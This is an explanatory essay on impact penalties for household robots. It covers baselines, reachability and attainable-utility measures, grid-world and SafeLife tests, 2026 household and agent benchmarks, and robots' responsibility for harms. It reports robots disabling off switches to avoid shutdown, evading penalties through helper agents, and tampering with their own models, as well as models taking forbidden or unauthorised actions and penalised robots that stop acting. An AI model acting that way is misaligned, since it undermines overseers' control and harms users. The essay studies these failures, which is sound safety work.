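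For the same reason, an impact penalty can't limit open-ended harm minimisation. Suppose that u counts all harm prevented, that each life saved is worth 1,000, and that each rescue has an impact of r. Every rescue then adds 1,000 − μr to the robot's score. If that amount is positive, the robot scores highest by rescuing as many people as it can, and if it is negative, by rescuing nobody. No value of μ makes the robot help a moderate amount and then stop. The penalty has to be combined with a limited task, and designing that task is a separate problem.

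The designer also has to find μ. The obvious method is to start with a μ so high that the robot does nothing, then lower it until the robot does something useful. In the dishes example, the useful range is 0.67 to 18, but a designer who started at 100 and went down in steps of 20 would miss it, because the robot would do nothing at μ = 20 and have no penalty at μ = 0. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow or may not exist. If anyone notices that an AI has acted, the news could affect policy or later AI development, and an AI able to foresee this could find that everything it might do has a large impact.

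*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single trade-off with a ranking. Deference comes first, then keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and finally a bounded task score. The designer still has to choose weights, but only has to set them far enough apart. The drawback is that the task score has little influence. Under such a strict ranking, the robot would choose plan B over plan A whatever their task scores, and it would choose to do nothing if that were an option.

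### Change compared with what?

The designer has to choose the baseline from which R measures distance. Suppose a guest is about to knock a vase off the kitchen table. The robot could reach it in time, but its task is the washing-up, and u doesn't depend on the vase.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the kitchen as it was when the robot began. The vase was intact then, so a broken vase adds to R whoever breaks it. This gives the robot a reason to save the vase, which would probably please Harriet. But it also gives the robot a reason to prevent every other change in the house. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the robot may take the dish off the belt. In Harriet's kitchen, it might take away the last slice of cake so that nobody eats it. This is called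 interference, which means blocking or undoing changes that other people or nature make, in order to keep measured impact low.

If R measures how far the world has moved from its state when the robot started work, the robot's task becomes unlimited again. Instead of preventing all harm, it now has to prevent all change, including good changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note in *Conservative Agency* that even the moving hands of a clock would count against the robot. If R covers the whole world, it also counts people everywhere eating dinner, cutting their hair and demolishing buildings. The robot is penalised even if it stands still, and it can always lower R by stopping one more change.

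*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) offers a formal test for whether a robot has an incentive to interfere. The test removes the task, leaving only the impact term. If the robot can then score better than it would by following its default course of action, such as standing still, it has an incentive to interfere. This is a good test for a household robot, which should have nothing to do when there are no dishes to wash.

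A designer can avoid interference by using the world without the robot as the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein make this precise by sending the robot's start-up signal through, say, an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. There is then a real possibility that the robot never came on, and the robot can estimate what the world would be like in that case. Later researchers mostly imagine a robot that is present but does nothing from the start, which is slightly different because a motionless robot can still be in the guest's way.

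Without the robot, the customer eats the sushi and the guest eats the cake, so neither adds to R. But the guest also breaks the vase, so letting it fall adds nothing to R either. If R counts every difference from the baseline, saving the vase adds to R without adding to u, which gives the robot a reason to stand by.

Harriet could make saving the vase part of the task, but the robot might then catch the vase and smash it afterwards. Suppose it earns 1 point for catching the vase and loses 0.1 for every minute the vase stays intact after it would otherwise have broken. Catching the vase and leaving it on the table for an hour scores 1 − 6 = −5, while catching it and smashing it a minute later scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Smashing it is an example of offsetting, which means undoing the good result of a task so that the world returns to its baseline. In a 2018 version by Krakovna and colleagues, the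 robot takes a vase off a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

Their 2020 paper suggests rewarding the robot for every moment the vase is intact, so that it would lose reward by breaking the vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the robot ignore other side effects. Some tasks have no clear point of completion to reward. And a robot that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off, which could weaken Harriet's control over it.

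Turner and colleagues instead have the robot compare, at each step, acting now with a baseline of doing nothing now, given everything that has already happened. The robot still has no reason to stop the guest from eating her cake. Once it has caught the vase, the baseline includes an intact vase, so breaking it would add to R. Each change the robot makes adds to R only once, the robot has no reason to undo it, and doing nothing never adds to R.

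But comparing only the next moment misses delayed damage. If the robot drops a vase from a high window, the vase is still intact a moment later, and it will then break no matter what the robot does next. The usual fix is to simulate the future twice, once with the action followed by inaction and once with inaction throughout. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot evaluated this way can't plan a series of actions. If it considers jumping, for example, the simulation assumes it will do nothing to prepare for landing.

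Even with these simulations, the robot may not clean up after itself. In an example from the 2020 paper, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the robot gets no reward for closing the door. If the baseline were the world without the robot, the robot would close the door, because in that world the door never opened.

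The table shows what each baseline favours when R counts every difference.

| Baseline | A guest is about to knock over the vase | A guest reaches for the last slice of cake | The robot has earned its reward for saving the vase | The robot has left the front door open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Save the vase | Take the cake away | Leave the vase alone | Close the door |
| World without the robot | Let it fall | Let her eat | Break the vase | Close the door |
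| Inaction from the present step | Let it fall | Let her eat | Leave the vase alone | Leave the door open |

Harriet would presumably want the robot to save the vase, let the guest eat, leave the vase alone afterwards and close the door. None of the baselines leads to all four behaviours. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise for the last two, in which the robot compares its whole plan for the next stretch of time with doing nothing during it. The robot would then close the door it had just opened, but would have no reason to undo something it did a year ago, which people may have come to rely on.

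Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box. Similarly, if a kitchen robot's arms go limp when it does nothing, the baseline against which its impact is measured while it carries soup already includes a spill, so the robot would not be penalised for spilling the soup. A designer could use a safer default, such as "put down whatever you are holding, then stop", but would have to work out a suitable default for each kind of job.

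Chance makes the comparison even harder. The 2020 paper considers a guest who knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The robot shouldn't interfere on those visits, and shouldn't break the vase itself on the other 90%. If it compares the kitchen with an average of all possible visits, the baseline contains nine-tenths of a vase. If the guest breaks the vase, that counts as a loss of 0.9, so the robot has a reason to stop her. It should instead compare the kitchen with how the guest would have left it on this visit without the robot. In a simulation, a programmer can replay the same random events without the robot, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this anywhere else.

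### Four ways to measure impact

The designer also needs a measure of how far the actual world has moved from the baseline. Physical distance doesn't work, because every action rearranges particles and the differences grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, which changes who wins. They don't think this should count as a high impact, since nobody could have predicted it. Naiff and Goel note that if a robot measured impact by how much mass moved, a slight shift in the planets' orbits over a billion years would count as a bigger impact than the death of everyone on Earth.

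**Coarse features.** Armstrong and Levinstein's first proposal is to describe the world by a long list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these, so that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. If V is the whole list of values, then

R = maxᵥ |P(V = v | robot on) − P(V = v | robot off)|.

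For a household, the list might include the number of intact glasses, the temperature of each room and the balance of Harriet's bank account. The formula finds the combination of values whose probability the robot changes most.

Taken literally, this formula misses ordinary damage. Suppose the list has ten yes-or-no facts, and without the robot all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. One of the facts is whether a particular glass breaks, so the glass has a 50% chance of breaking anyway. If the robot makes sure it breaks, the probability of each combination changes by only about 0.001, so R is about 0.001. Adding up all the changes and halving the total gives 0.5, which is the actual rise in the chance that the glass breaks. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula could work, and a household robot would need one.

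**Relative reachability.** Krakovna and colleagues measure which situations the robot can no longer bring about. Let reach(s, x) be the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the robot needs to get from state s to state x by the best route, and γ is a number slightly below 1. It is 1 if the robot is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With s as the actual state, s′ as the baseline state, and |S| as the number of possible states,

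d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(0, reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x)).

For example, a kitchen with one door, open or closed, and one vase, intact or broken, has four possible states. The robot can open or close the door in one step and break the vase in one step, but can't mend it. With γ = 0.9 and a baseline in which the door is closed and the vase intact, opening the door has an impact of about 0.05, because the robot needs a step to close it again. Breaking the vase has an impact of about 0.48, because the robot can never again reach either state with an intact vase.

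Simpler measures penalise the robot only if it can no longer return to the baseline. Making an omelette already rules out that return, so further damage would add no penalty. According to the 2020 paper, breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would count the same.

**Attainable utility.** Turner and colleagues measure how an action changes the robot's ability to do other jobs. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well it could do at job i from now on if it first took action a, and let ∅ again stand for doing nothing. The impact of a is

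R(a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(∅).

Suppose the other jobs are arranging flowers, laying the table and vacuuming, and that after doing nothing the robot could score 5, 10 and 5 on them. Breaking the vase cuts the flower-arranging score to 0 and, because of the shards, the vacuuming score to 4, so its impact is 6/20 = 0.3. Increases count as impact too, so taking the key to a cupboard with a better vacuum cleaner, which raises the vacuuming score to 9, has an impact of 4/20 = 0.2.

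Turner and colleagues have a good reason to penalise a robot even for becoming more capable. If Harriet is about to switch the robot off, hiding from her preserves its ability to do every other job, so a measure that counted only losses wouldn't penalise hiding. The comparison also has to look far enough ahead. In one of their examples, the robot will go off after two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only other job is staying on, which earns a point per step. If the robot compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the difference is only 1 point, since it could still disable the switch after waiting. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, comparing disabling the switch with actually being off would give a penalty of 250.

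**Future tasks.** The 2020 paper rewards the robot for leaving the house fit for whatever Harriet might ask next. It also imagines a second robot that has done nothing since the start. Suppose task i would take the real robot nᵢ steps from here and the idle one nᵢ′ steps, and let F(i) be the probability of that task. In a world without chance events, the bonus at the end of the current task is

β Σᵢ F(i) γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′),

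where β sets how much future tasks matter.

If putting flowers in the vase would take the idle robot three steps, then with γ = 0.9 this task contributes 0.9³ = 0.729 to the bonus before weighting. It contributes nothing if the real robot has broken the vase. If the real robot has moved the vase closer, so that the task would take only one step, it still contributes 0.729, because the bonus uses the larger of the two step counts. If the guest would have broken the vase anyway, the task contributes nothing whatever the robot does. The robot therefore has no reason to take cake from a guest. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this bonus passes their interference test in any world without chance events. In such worlds it gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

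None of these measures automatically separates good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, and so releases a little toxic waste rather than a lot of harmless waste. A cleaning robot with a similar penalty might leave a spoonful of drain cleaner in a mug rather than splash a litre of water on the floor. The designer could give more weight to the features, jobs or future tasks that people care about, but that requires specifying what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

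### Would it catch a falling child?

With either of the inaction baselines, Robbie stays at home. People in Somalia are hungry in the baseline too, so their hunger adds nothing to R. Going there would earn no points for the washing-up and would change a lot, so it scores worse than standing still. The same is true of every other plan that does nothing for the dishes, so the robot can reject them all without simulating any. Combining an impact penalty with a limited task therefore removes the duty to fix the world without using a loyalty weight.

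Suppose a child slips off a kitchen chair while the robot is at the sink. If the robot carries on with plan B, it scores 0.9 − 0.05μ. If it catches the child and then finishes the dishes, u is still 0.9, but R rises by some amount c, because the child would otherwise have been hurt. The score is then 0.9 − (0.05 + c)μ, which is lower for any positive μ. Measures that count only losses can make c zero. The robot is then indifferent to whether the child is hurt, and might let her fall to finish the dishes a few seconds sooner.

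Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, found this pattern in a small simulated world. They based it on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent earned points for reaching a goal quickly, and in one layout it could take a shortcut by smashing a vat with a person inside. When it was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because smashing the vat shortened its route. It never freed a person trapped away from that route. Adding a penalty for side effects cut rescues in the shortcut layout to 0.3%.

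The team then added a term for the trapped person's situation, which the agent estimated from its own experience of getting stuck in vats. With both terms, the agent rescued the person 99.8% of the time and left 99.2% of empty vats intact. The result comes from a toy world with one kind of danger, but it supports making rescue part of the task.

Armstrong and Levinstein discuss the larger case of an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser that could deflect it. They suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one of the laser's two coordinates and has an objective that counts only the case where the other AI is off. The laser would probably miss in that case, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still count its own impact as low. They concede that this fails for robots that can move around and see each other, so it wouldn't help in a kitchen.

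Another of their ideas suits a household better. The designer can leave the content of the AI's messages out of R, while still counting everything else it does. A kitchen robot could then shout "careful!" without being penalised for preventing an accident. This removes the robot's reason not to warn people but doesn't give it a reason to warn them, so the designer would still have to make warnings part of the task. The robot could also still do plenty of harm by talking.

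If catching the child is part of the task and earns v points, the robot catches her whenever v exceeds μc, which is 0.2 when μ = 2 and c = 0.1. But if the robot earns v only once and its impact is measured against a world in which it was never switched on, it is penalised for every minute that the child stays unhurt, and has a reason to let her fall again. Rewarding it for every minute she is safe would remove that reason, but would also give it a reason to keep her off chairs altogether, as Williamson's humanoids would. Inaction from the present step looks like the better baseline here, because the robot is penalised for the rescue only once and has no reason to reverse it.

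Nayebi's ranking has a different problem with emergencies. In the one-step version, the robot always proposes its action and waits for a human to approve it or switch it off. Waiting is sensible before the robot throws out unlabelled jars, but the child would have fallen before anyone answered. A robot that acts without waiting will sometimes be wrong, and in *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of robots in the home, wrongful interventions generally outnumbered missed ones, although one model often failed to act.

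The designer also has to specify which rescues count. A term that covers only children in the same room keeps Robbie in the kitchen. If the term covers every child in the world and has no cap, each further rescue adds v − μc, so Robbie still leaves for Somalia.

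## How well have impact penalties worked in tests?

Impact penalties have worked well in small simulated worlds and fairly well in one larger one. Most of those experiments took place between 2018 and 2020. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure side effects in simulated homes and office software, but the AI models they test have no impact penalty.

### Boxes, vases and sushi

The early experiments used grid worlds, in which a simulated robot moves one square at a time across a board. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained a robot by trial and error in several of these, including the sushi restaurant and the conveyor belt with the vase. In another, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. The researchers also scored the robot's behaviour in each world but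 didn't give the robot the score. A score of 1 meant it did the job without damage, and 0 meant it did the damage that the world was designed to test for.

In the box world, the robot scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with either relative reachability or attainable utility. It also scored 0 with a simpler penalty that measured only whether it could return to the baseline, because moving the box in either direction made returning impossible.

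The sushi and vase worlds tested whether a penalty could make a robot behave worse. With no penalty, the robot scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. When the relative reachability penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the sushi score fell to 0 because the robot took the dish off the belt. When the baseline was a world without the robot (and γ = 0.99), the vase score fell to 0 because the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back, which let it break. The robot avoided both mistakes when the baseline was what would happen if it did nothing from the present step onward.

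These scores show each penalty at its best, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of μ between 0.1 and 300 for every penalty in every world and kept whichever gave the best hidden score. That is a fair way to compare penalties, but nobody has a hidden score for a real kitchen. If a designer had one, the robot could use it as its objective and would not need a penalty.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five worlds. The robot had to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner, avoid bumping into a person, leave its off switch working, save a vase without putting it back on the belt, and avoid blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

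| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the present step | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The same, counting only losses | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
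| Attainable utility, world without the robot | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Relative reachability, world without the robot | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Relative reachability did worse here, but Turner and colleagues gave it a different baseline and counted only losses. They expect it would also pass all five tests with the design choices they used for attainable utility. The table is therefore better evidence about baselines than about which measure is best.

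The most encouraging result is that the other jobs the robot had to stay able to do could be generated at random. Turner and colleagues created each job by giving arbitrary points to every possible state of the world, so none of the jobs had anything to do with crates or people. They used 30 jobs by default, but five were enough in the crate world. A designer may therefore not need to guess what people will want from the robot later, at least in a world this small.

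The penalised robots in the table could simulate the future perfectly. A robot without a simulator passed four of the tests but disabled its off switch unless μ was above 1. With μ that high, it refused to finish any task that ended at a goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run. The robot could then do no other job, so its impact was 1 and its total score was 1 − μ, which was negative.

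In a 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues counted side effects per run. They added a puzzle in which boxes block the way to some coins, and the robot can save time by pushing the boxes into places where they get stuck. Without the future-tasks bonus, the robot caused two side effects per run with two boxes and three with three. Calculating the bonus exactly eliminated side effects with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. Estimating it with a neural network worked within memory for both versions and reduced side effects to 0.53 per run with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

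Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of possible arrangements of objects. It ran out of memory on three boxes, which suggests it would not work in a kitchen. Thirty objects that can each be in or out of place have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible arrangements, which makes about 10¹⁸ pairs. Any version that works in a home will have to rely on estimates, and in these tests the versions that used estimates did not prevent all damage.

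### A larger world

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced SafeLife in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) as a benchmark for methods of this kind. It has billions of possible states and builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A robot moves around the grid and earns points for a task such as building grey cells or removing red ones. It earns no points for green patterns, and disturbing them counts as a side effect.

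In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility there with only one other job. They trained a network to compress what the robot sees into a single number, which served as the score for that other job. They then compared the robot with one trained the same way but without a penalty.

On the easiest building task, the penalised robot caused 28% as many side effects as the unpenalised one. It caused 63% as many on a building task with more green cells, about 75% as many on the task of removing red cells, and 39% as many on a task where new yellow cells kept appearing at random. It earned 11% more points than the unpenalised robot on the yellow-cell task, and fewer points only on the building task with more green cells.

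They also tested a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the starting state. On the two tasks where attainable utility did worst, the cruder penalty prevented more side effects, though the robot earned less reward. Little changed in those worlds unless the robot changed it. In a world where yellow cells appeared at random, the robot with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. A home with people in it is more like that world, because things change there without the robot doing anything.

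These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. However, the main tests put each robot in the eight worlds it had trained in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds. Turner and colleagues were also surprised to find that using four or eight other jobs worked no better than using one. Since the robot learns by making mistakes, it can also do expensive damage before it has learned anything from the penalty.

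### Asking people which changes matter

A robot could also ask its owner what it may change, as Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed in 2018. Their robot has a list of features of its surroundings. It knows it may change some of them, and it asks a person about others. It picks its questions by minimax regret, which means choosing the question whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose Harriet wants the kitchen floor mopped, and the robot knows it may move the chairs, which lets it mop 2 square metres. If it could also move the recycling bin, it could mop 6, and if it could roll up the rug, it could mop 9. It has time for one question. If it asks about the bin, the worst case is that Harriet refuses but would have agreed about the rug, so the robot mops 7 square metres less than it could have. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that she refuses but would have agreed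 about the bin, so it mops 4 square metres less. The robot should ask about the rug because the worst-case loss is smaller.

With this approach, no one has to decide in general which changes are bad, but the robot can only ask about features on its list. If the list leaves out who gave Harriet her mugs, for example, the robot will never ask about the one from her grandmother. Krakovna and colleagues find such approaches promising but object that someone has to supply the features.

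Sandhya Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Shlomo Zilberstein took a different approach in 2020. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, the robot learns a separate penalty for bad side effects, then reduces that penalty as far as it can while staying close to the best possible score on its task. The designer has to decide how much of the task score the robot may give up, which is easier to judge than μ. In the dishes example, a robot that may give up a tenth of its score would choose plan B, which leaves one burnt pan to soak, regardless of the units used to measure impact. It cannot choose to do nothing, because that would give up the whole score. If every way of getting nine-tenths of the dishes done would smash something valuable, the robot would have to smash it, unless the designer also let it stop and ask.

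Lindner and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas, so that the robot asks for feedback when the measured impact is high. This seems sensible for a household robot, which would then interrupt Harriet about the rug but not about every plate. It is unclear how well a robot would learn from the answers. Krakovna and colleagues expect this to depend on whether people give feedback in a wide range of situations.

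### What the penalties still get wrong

The tests did not show how to choose μ. In SafeLife, the robot did well when μ rose to 0.1 during training. It became more cautious at 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. Lowering μ step by step works only if the designer can recognise when the robot is no longer safe, and Naiff and Goel point out that the robot may foresee long-term effects that the designer doesn't.

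An experiment with current models suggests that putting a price on actions can have a similar effect. In *HomeLoop*, a simulated home, reading a sensor costs 1 unit and messaging the emergency services costs 42. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 12 of 20 tasks without seeing these prices and 10 when the researchers showed them. In one task, after seeing the prices, it left the laundry in the dryer and told the resident about it, calling this "the best inexpensive option". The prices don't measure impact, and with one run per task the difference in scores could be chance. But a robot with too high a μ would neglect its chores in the same way.

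A penalty also depends on the robot's model of the world. A robot that doesn't know that red wine stains would treat a glass spilled on the carpet as a mess it can wipe up. Better predictions help here, but a robot that can trace every effect of its actions may find that everything it does has a high impact, and stop acting. Lindner and colleagues warn that if the designer then lowers μ until the robot acts again, the penalty may no longer prevent serious damage. Naiff and Goel add that a robot has a reason to tamper with its own model, because this makes its impact look low without changing anything in the world.

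None of the grid worlds included a task that is dangerous to interrupt, such as carrying soup or driving on a winding road, so the tests don't show how well a penalty works when doing nothing is harmful.

The helper problem is harder to fix. Stuart Armstrong showed in 2020 that a robot can get round some penalties by creating a second agent, or helper, as Naiff and Goel summarise. Attainable utility measures what the robot itself could do. In the earlier example, taking the key to a cupboard with a better vacuum cleaner had an impact of 0.2 because it raised the robot's vacuuming score. If the robot builds a helper that takes the key instead, the robot's own score stays the same, so that part of the impact disappears. This works only if building the helper doesn't incur a large penalty and the robot doesn't control the helper once it starts acting, because the helper's actions would then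 count as the robot's own. According to Naiff and Goel, these conditions are not very restrictive.

A helper can hide gains this way, but not losses. If the helper breaks the vase, the robot can no longer arrange flowers, and its measured impact rises. Relative reachability and the future-tasks bonus count only losses, so a helper doesn't directly evade them. It can still weaken them, because a robot that has gained enough power can do a lot of damage and still be able to reach every state it could reach before. Measures based on coarse features avoid this problem because they use features of the world itself, so they register that the key is missing whether the robot or the helper took it.

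This is a problem for attainable utility, because counting gains stopped the agent from disabling its off switch in the grid worlds. Counting only losses would close the loophole but restore the robot's incentive to disable the switch.

### Side effects in current models

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models that can see images and control a simulated robot arm. They built 91 household scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm, such as "close the microwave" when a cat is in the door's path. The right response is always to decline. They also asked each model, without giving it control of the arm, whether following the instruction would be risky.

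| Model | Judged the instruction risky | Declined because of the danger | Caused the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

Across all twelve models, the robot caused the harm in 37.4% of runs, and in 49.7% when only the image revealed the danger. The models' instructions already included a simple low-impact rule, which told them not to touch objects that the task didn't involve. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its written thoughts. An impact penalty based on the model's own predictions would probably have missed many of these cases too.

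Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the harm rate to 30.4%. Chang and colleagues also tested models that output arm movements directly. These caused less harm, mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. When the team trained one of them on harmless versions of the tasks, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

Their scenes test whether a dangerous arrangement occurs in a simulator, not whether anyone gets hurt. RoboHarm, a smaller benchmark they cite, includes a real robot but has only five tasks.

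In *HomeLoop*, the robot has to find out what caused an alarm before it responds. Three of the six models usually switched off the stove or the water within a second, and in 39 of the 40 cases where they did this, they hadn't yet looked at an image. Of 122 failed runs, 42 involved a forbidden action and 16 a missed intervention. Only Gemma 4 31B avoided forbidden actions altogether, but it made just one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made. In ten other simulated homes, it took forbidden actions in 15 of 174 runs, and in seven of those it turned off the stove while a resident was cooking.

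AI agents that work on computers have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made a change the user hadn't authorised, such as editing the wrong item. Every task contained a trap, so ordinary requests would presumably go wrong less often. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed more than 95% of a curated set of harmless tasks but did so safely only 37% of the time.

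The results in *AgentHorizon* (2026) suggest that a second model watching for side effects would be a poor replacement for an impact penalty. Models judged recordings of other agents' work and had to say what kind of mistake each agent had made. The best judge of side effects, GPT-5.5, correctly identified 24% of them, compared with 78% of critical mistakes. Newer models may do better.

### Emergencies outside the task

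In 2025, Tong and colleagues built a small world with water vats in which a robot faced an emergency unrelated to its task. The side-effect penalty cut rescues to almost zero. None of the household tests includes such an emergency.

In *HomeLoop*, a smoke alarm signals the fire, and the robot is instructed to help the residents. In one version, the robot also has groceries to bring in while a pan burns. GPT-6 Astra dealt with the fire first in both runs, which is reassuring, although dealing with the fire was already part of its job. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), finding hazards is the whole task. In the scenes Chang and colleagues built, nobody comes to harm unless the robot acts, so a robot that never moved would cause no harm.

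The 2019 pallet test counts a possible rescue as a failure. Turner and colleagues meant the test to represent a robot that gets in the way of workers, but on the grid, a pallet being delivered to someone looks the same as one about to run that person over.

The household results therefore don't cover the child slipping off a kitchen chair. They don't show how often a robot washing dishes would notice her, whether it would stop to catch her, or how high μ could go before the robot let her fall. A test could run the same chore many times at different values of μ, with a child falling in some runs and jumping down on purpose in others. The jumps are needed because a robot could otherwise get a perfect rescue rate by grabbing every child who climbed on a chair.

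## Which harms should a household robot be responsible for?

A designer has to decide whether catching a falling child is part of a household robot's job before anyone can test whether the robot does it. The designer faces the same decision about a guest near a hot pan, a fire next door, and bruises that nobody in the house will explain. These decisions define the robot's sphere of responsibility.

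### Task, abilities and setting

*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) explains why "do no harm", a principle it takes from medical ethics, is harder to program than it sounds. A robot can't follow the principle until someone has specified which harms it is responsible for, and the paper argues that this depends on the robot's task, abilities and setting.

An eldercare robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall upstairs, though it may be responsible for phoning the emergency services if it can tell that someone has fallen. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has arguably caused the infection that follows, rather than merely allowed it, because it took on the operation and failed to finish it properly. The same applies to a kitchen robot that lights the hob for Harriet's soup and then leaves it unattended.

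A robot's responsibility may also depend on who is present. Hutler and colleagues think a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object, but might not be responsible when a competent adult takes a risk, because people should be free to make their own decisions and answer for them. So if Harriet climbs on a wobbly chair, the robot could warn her but shouldn't lift her down. One member of the team is building a database that links the features of objects to the vulnerabilities of the people present. A marble would then count as a hazard when a toddler is in the room, but not when Harriet is alone.

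This works less well for Harriet's father, who has early dementia and wants to fry an egg. To decide whether to treat him as a competent adult, the robot would have to judge how far his decisions are his own. Hutler and colleagues doubt that we want robots to make such judgements about patients.

They also argue that an owner can't set the sphere to zero. Under their Partnership Principle, a person may use an autonomous robot for a task only if she reasonably believes that it won't violate her own moral or legal obligations while doing it. If Harriet may not leave a baby alone in the bath, the robot she asks to bathe him may not either. The principle covers only obligations that bear on the task. Even if Singer is right that Harriet ought to give away most of her money, her dishwashing robot doesn't inherit that duty. The principle therefore sets a minimum, and the designer still has to decide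 how far beyond it the robot should go.

### Where could a designer draw the boundary?

Suppose the robot sees smoke from the neighbour's window at two in the morning. On another day, it notices finger-shaped bruises on the arm of a boy who lives in the house. It doesn't know how he got them, and Harriet is one of the people who might have caused them.

The robot's role is the most obvious boundary, but it is too narrow. A dishwashing robot would be responsible for scalding water, broken glass and knives left point-up in the rack, and buyers would know what they were getting. But it would have no responsibility to report smoke next door, which can't be right when all it has to do is make a phone call. The designer could write such calls into the role, but would need a reason other than the role itself for including them.

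Having begun a task is another ground for responsibility. Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Do I have to help if I witness a car accident?* explains that bystanders in Illinois needn't help, but can be liable if they start and then stop. One reason for this rule is that other people may stop helping once somebody has taken over. In 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice on an English road and tried to wave down the traffic. Police arrived, and he left in an ambulance. The officers swept up the debris, removed their warning sign and drove away. Within half an hour, two drivers died in a head-on crash on the same ice. *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (Leggatt and Burrows, 2024) sets out these facts and assumes that Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if the police had not come.

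A household robot could take the place of other helpers every day, because parents who see it in the room may stop watching their toddler. It should therefore tell them before it leaves. But starting to help can't be the only ground for responsibility, since a robot could then avoid responsibility for a fire at the neighbour's house by not helping.

Nearness is often a stand-in for what the robot can see or do. In a simulation in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), a vacuuming robot can warn a person about a dangerous mess only if both are in the same room. But if Harriet's mother collapses during a video call from another city and only the robot is looking at the screen, it should call an ambulance, however far away she is. Counting everyone the robot can see as near would make it responsible for too many people, because a robot with access to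 every camera in the city would be near everybody there.

A robot can't be responsible for what it is unable to do, but ability is a poor outer limit on responsibility because robots can extend their abilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their robot a rule against injuring people or allowing them to be injured. The penalty for suspending this rule for one step is 40,000 times the penalty for suspending the rule about clean floors. With those weights, the robot might have good reason to follow the person from room to room just to be able to warn them. A robot with a phone also has some ability to help almost anyone, so a limit based on ability wouldn't solve the Somalia problem.

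Who is better able to help also matters at the neighbour's fire. LSU Law Center advises doctors at an emergency not to interfere with more skilled people, and adds that a farm vet may be better at delivering a baby than an internist who hasn't seen a birth in 20 years. A robot in a burning hallway might likewise get in the firefighters' way. Before they arrive, though, the case for sending in the robot is stronger than the case for sending in Harriet. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* points out that machines presumably have no right to self-preservation.

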